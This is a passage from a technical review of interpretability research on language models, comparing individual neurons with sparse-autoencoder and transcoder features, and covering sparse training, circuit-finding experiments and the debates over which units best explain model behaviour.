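Later in 2023, in a project called *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early MLP layers but could not explain it in terms of individual neurons. The facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, each of which helped with many athletes. Failing to find an explanation is weaker evidence than finding a mechanism, but the result fits the superposition account better than the idea that a few neurons store each fact.

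### Recovering the features

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt. It takes a layer's activations $h$, computes the activations $f_i$ of a large set of learned features, and rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of their directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

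Training adjusts the weight matrix $W_e$, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h).$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises activation, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with only a few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The loss has no term for human concepts or for what the model later does with $h$.

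Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with from 512 to 131,072 learned features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. They set aside 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples.

One member of the team then scored learned features and neurons blind. To avoid the bias towards top activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from each interval against a single overall hypothesis. The score reflected how confident the annotator was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activations and the effect on output tokens. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't come up with any hypothesis. The median interval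 of a learned feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from one annotator with a stake in the result and only 412 intervals across 162 units.

In a bigger test, Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote an explanation of each unit from its activations, then used the explanation to distinguish tokens that the unit makes more likely from random tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

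The autoencoder was not trained on these output effects, so the comparison is fairer than OpenAI's in GPT-2 XL, where the higher-scoring directions had been optimised for the score. However, there were eight times as many learned features as neurons, so each feature could be narrower and therefore easier to describe, which may explain part of the gap.

The clearest case is a learned feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The team found only one neuron with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The feature's direction puts substantial weight on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of languages. Someone reading this model one neuron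 at a time would have missed the feature. An autoencoder trained on a second copy of the model, with a different random start, found a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

The team picked this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to check by computer, so the feature isn't typical. A one-layer model is also a favourable case, because a feature's effect on its output is almost linear. The autoencoder also loses information. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction harmed the model's performance 21% as much as removing the whole MLP layer would. Sparse autoencoders still became the usual tool for finding features, but later work raised doubts about what they find.

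### Could each neuron have one meaning?

Extracting features afterwards would be unnecessary if a network could learn monosemantic neurons in the first place. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to encourage this by changing the nonlinear function. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by its share under the softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1:

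$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

If one of four neurons has a sum of 4 and the rest have 0, it outputs about 3.8. If all four have a sum of 1, each outputs only 0.25. The function thus preserves strong activity in a few neurons better than weak activity in many, so it mostly suppresses a feature spread thinly over a layer.

In randomised, blinded tests, *Softmax Linear Units* found that the SoLU activation function substantially increased the share of neurons that looked interpretable, with little or no loss in performance. But the researchers called SoLU a "double-edged sword". In a passage quoted in *Interpretability isn't free*, they suspect that many other features, essential to performance, don't line up with neurons.

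Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be represented by a combination of neurons. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token.

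- If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three cases it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, for a loss of $\ln 3$. The average is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network can always narrow the answer down to two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models are trained with this kind of loss.

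Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because a rotation can produce them too, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, if two features lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they don't interfere, yet each of the two neurons responds to both features.

The argument from the four features depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the network could use one each for A, B and C, represent D by leaving all three off, and reach zero loss with every neuron monosemantic. A real layer can't have a neuron for everything in language, but a much wider layer might come much closer.

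Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer, and allowed only the eight largest activations through on each token. A language model described 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate each one. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width. Width alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from limiting the activations. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the smaller ordinary model to predict text equally well.

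This is decent evidence against the strongest reading of Anthropic's conclusion, but it doesn't refute it. The test examples leaned towards strong activations, where neurons seem most specific to one concept, and children's stories contain far fewer concepts than the text a chatbot learns from.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to test superposition more realistically than toy models do. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and each original neuron was spread over about 20 in the smaller layer. One of the new neurons combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Compressing a wide, sparse layer is therefore enough to produce polysemantic neurons, but it is still an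 assumption that ordinary training does something equivalent.

### Removing connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried limiting the connections between units instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units. The constraint also gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating its axes would fill the matrices with nonzero weights.

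The team chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

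Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for their explanation of the circuit than its plausibility alone.

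Not every unit in these circuits had one meaning across all the training data, and in harder tasks the model still spread concepts over several units, though much less than ordinary models do. The circuits may also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly replicated the smaller circuits on English text, but then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the network was removed. One responded to women's names in the reduced circuit and to men's names in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about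 weight-sparse training.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided that problem by leaving the network whole and studying one weight at a time. They ablated a weight, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Weights are connections, not neurons, so this supports the neuron view only indirectly. The results suggest that sparse training makes a model's own parts easier to interpret, though most remain unexplained.

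Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model switched to the other mark more often. A year later, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it was still difficult to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

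## Do learned features explain a model better than its neurons?

In 2023, learned features were clearly better than neurons at explaining Anthropic's one-layer model, and much of the field then built its tools on sparse autoencoders. By 2025, researchers had trained autoencoders on far larger models and could test how much they helped in practice. The results were disappointing, so several groups tested neurons again.

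### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute to train. The team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, at least for the time being, in part because of this result and because attempts at other practical tasks, such as making a model forget something, had also failed.

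In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks and found no advantage over simple baselines. Autoencoders also did no better at spotting spurious correlations or bad data. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that autoencoders kept looking promising until the team found a strong baseline. They don't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

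Neither result is much evidence about neurons, because a linear probe can use every neuron at once. A probe also requires labelled examples of the concept, so it can't reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

The usual tests of autoencoders may not measure what people think they do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones, mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. One handicapped version kept its directions fixed at random values. Another, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). For one type of autoencoder, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for automated descriptions and the ordinary version scored 0.90. For another type, the soft-frozen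 version reconstructed 79% of the variance in the activations and the ordinary version 85%.

These near-matches are weaker evidence against learned features than they seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length perpendicular to it, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The version with fully fixed directions reconstructed only 58% of the variance. It also scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version, though it did equally well in some probing tests.

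Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Good scores on the standard tests are therefore weak evidence that the model uses the features an autoencoder learns. The researchers call their results a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

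### Neurons on the autoencoders' own tests

If these tests can't certify learned features, it is worth knowing how neurons score on them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a standard set of autoencoder tests on MLP neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. It takes the vector $x$ that enters the layer and tries to produce the layer's output:

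$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)\, d_i.$$

Each learned feature $i$ has an encoder $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder $d_i$, which it adds to the output. The numbers $c_i$ and the vector $b$ are learned constants. An autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can trace a path through that step.

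The description test measured how well a language model's summary of each unit predicted whether the unit would be active on new text. One researcher also inspected 50 units of each kind by hand, without knowing where they came from. The table gives the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Superficial" units respond to something like a particular word, and "conceptual" units respond to a topic or sentiment.

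| Unit | Description score | Conceptual | Superficial | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active per token | 0.772 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Neurons of a random network | 0.679 | not inspected | | |

A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its neurons score 0.679, presumably because they still react differently to different words, and a description of those words can predict their activations. A score of 0.7 on this test therefore shows almost nothing about what a network has learned. Autoencoder features score 0.103 above the random network and ordinary neurons only 0.031 above it, so the gap between them looks much larger than it does in the raw scores. But keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raises the neurons'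 gain to 0.093, about 90% of the autoencoder's. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B. The reported uncertainties are around 0.25, so none of these differences is precise.

The annotator, working by hand, could interpret 14 of the 50 neurons, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features. With samples this small, only the transcoder's lead is large enough to take seriously, and most of it came from superficial features. The annotator also saw only the ten texts that activated each unit most, and neurons tend to look most interpretable on such texts.

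The ten neurons kept together reconstruct only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders and transcoders offer only limited advantages. It seems safer to conclude only that a neuron's strong activations are about as easy to describe as a learned feature's, but that those activations account for a small part of what the layer outputs.

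### Circuits made of neurons

Easy descriptions matter less if the units don't explain the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford University, tested this by looking for circuits. One of their tasks is to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They measured the model's preference $m$ as the difference between its scores for the two verbs. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

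$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.75. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should then disappear.

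Each circuit consists of the units with the largest estimated effects on $m$. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP activations needed about one-hundredth as many units as circuits built from MLP outputs. The likely reason is that each neuron adds a vector with 4,096 coordinates to the output, so one neuron's effect can be spread over thousands of output coordinates.

Circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller. The researchers closed this gap with a better ranking method, RelP. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the given input, then multiplies each unit's change in activation by its effect on $m$ in the simplified model. They used the simplified model only for ranking and tested the circuits on the real one. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Neurons were also competitive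 with autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. However, subject-verb agreement in template sentences is a simple task, and more complicated behaviour may require more than 200 neurons.

A second experiment asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used a type of transcoder to trace these steps in a different model. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a high estimated effect and picked out 23 whose descriptions, from Transluce's 2024 catalogue, seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched Anthropic's categories. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital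 of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases.

This is good evidence that some neurons carry steps of the model's reasoning. It is not evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. Some of those descriptions also fit loosely. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

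Transluce had already bet on neurons in 2024, when it described every neuron in this model. In 2026 its researchers gave several reasons to prefer them:

- Neurons are part of the model, so using them involves no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. An autoencoder always misses something, and circuits built from its features need extra "error" units that nobody can interpret.
- Learned features have faults of their own. A concept can split into several narrower features, or a general feature can stay inactive where a more specific one has taken over part of its job.
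- Researchers can follow neurons throughout a model's training, while learned features would need repeated retraining.
- Newer architectures may make neurons sparser. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs.

They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons.

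### Neurons inside transcoders

Transcoders should explain a model better than its neurons do if they separate the meanings mixed together in each neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons.

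These models have gated neurons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to work out which input direction each neuron responds to. A gated neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_g \cdot x$ and $u = w_u \cdot x$ are two weighted sums of the input. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $gu$. The activation is strongly positive along $w_g + w_u$, where both sums are large and positive, and strongly negative along $w_g - w_u$, where $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity with those of the same neuron above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

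Ye and colleagues found that only 3.2% of their transcoder's features had a decoder closely aligned with a neuron's output direction. But neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of the features in one set of transcoders but 58% to 83% of feature activations. These figures use the looser threshold. With the stricter one, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features supplied over half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders, and the lowest share was 14%.

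The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder's computation and the original layer's. The researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer, which record how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features. Part of this difference is expected, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons and the researchers selected neuron features for resembling neurons. Still, if the other features were accurate combinations of neurons, they should have contributed more. The test covers only small changes to the input, not larger interventions.

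A feature that the model really uses should also recur when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Among TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, one with 32,000 features had about 9,800 that recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. Another with a million features had 22,000 that recurred, and just under half of those were neuron features. The result did not hold for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own threshold and make up most of the 13. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest of those recurring features, which are probably the best evidence that transcoders find something stable beyond the neurons.

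The researchers then studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Zeroing those neurons lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%. A transcoder had 87 features that wrote to the same part of the output, and 63 of them had decoders that closely matched the neurons'. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 31%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. They may be wrong, because removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75%, which suggests that the other 24 matter once the 63 are gone.

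Finally, they replaced whole MLP layers with their most active neurons. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs much better. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because they trained the map partly on the same measure of predictions used to compare the two methods.

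### What learned features add

In the same experiments, transcoders captured some things that single neurons did not, most clearly word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers chose the single neuron or transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated it contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for none with the model's neurons. Combinations of neurons do carry this information, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023. In these experiments, a classifier using eight neurons separated the pairs from similar text almost perfectly. Not every transcoder has features for word pairs, though. On Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder scored 21.7% and a standard TopK version scored 2.6%.

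Learned features also keep their meaning better at weaker activations. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then decided which of the two units a new excerpt activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

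The best illustration of how a transcoder can untangle neurons comes from a prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 respond to it:

- one is active on "red" but also on "transparent";
- one is active on colour words in general;
- one is active on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

None of the three neurons means "red" by itself. The researchers' own transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". One of these features was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons, two with weights of 0.68 and 0.38 and two with small weights. This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the most heavily weighted neuron alone. In this case, the combination is a better unit than any of its neurons. This is only one example, though, and on the same prompt a transcoder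 from Google's Gemma Scope collection left the three neurons' mixtures largely intact.

### Why the studies disagree

The earlier and later results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured neurons in different places and in different ways. Using MLP outputs puts neurons at a huge disadvantage for reasons unrelated to whether they have meanings. Counting every weak activation also puts them at a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic's annotator judged neurons over their full range of activations and usually could not suggest any meaning, while the newer studies that favour neurons mostly keep the strongest activations.

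Ignoring weak activations may be reasonable for someone who wants to know why a model chose a particular word, since keeping only a small number of strongly active neurons seems to preserve most of what determines the prediction. But anyone who wants to monitor a model for a concept also needs to know what the relevant neuron does when it is weakly active.

The answer also depends on the metric. Transcoders do better on reconstruction, while neurons with a trained correction do better on preserving predictions. On the 113 classification tasks, single neurons matched or beat single transcoder features in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, but the word pairs show that a unit can do well on such tasks without being specific to the concept. Neuron features are generally most common in later layers, and word pairs occur mostly in early ones, so studies of layer 2 and layer 22 of the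 same model can correctly reach opposite conclusions.

### Small groups of neurons

The "red" example suggests a compromise, in which the unit is a small group of neurons that are active together. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva look for such units directly. They arrange a layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

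$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ gives the weights of the neurons in one group, and each row of $Y$ records how strongly that group is active on each token. The weights can be negative, but a group's activation is always zero or positive, so the group is either absent or present to some degree. Each group is a direction in the sense used earlier, with most of its weight on a few neurons, so a reader can see which parts of the model it consists of. Arora and colleagues regard this method as compatible with theirs, and their Dallas experiment already changed neurons in groups.

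The transcoder results provide some support for groups of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, when a typical transcoder feature was active, the neuron it most resembled was among the 128 most active neurons about 63% of the time. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them about 75% of the time, compared with about 1% for a randomly chosen neuron. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski clustered the activations of single neurons, they found no connection between the clusters and the features transcoders learn. They also have no method for interpreting features spread over dozens or hundreds of neurons.
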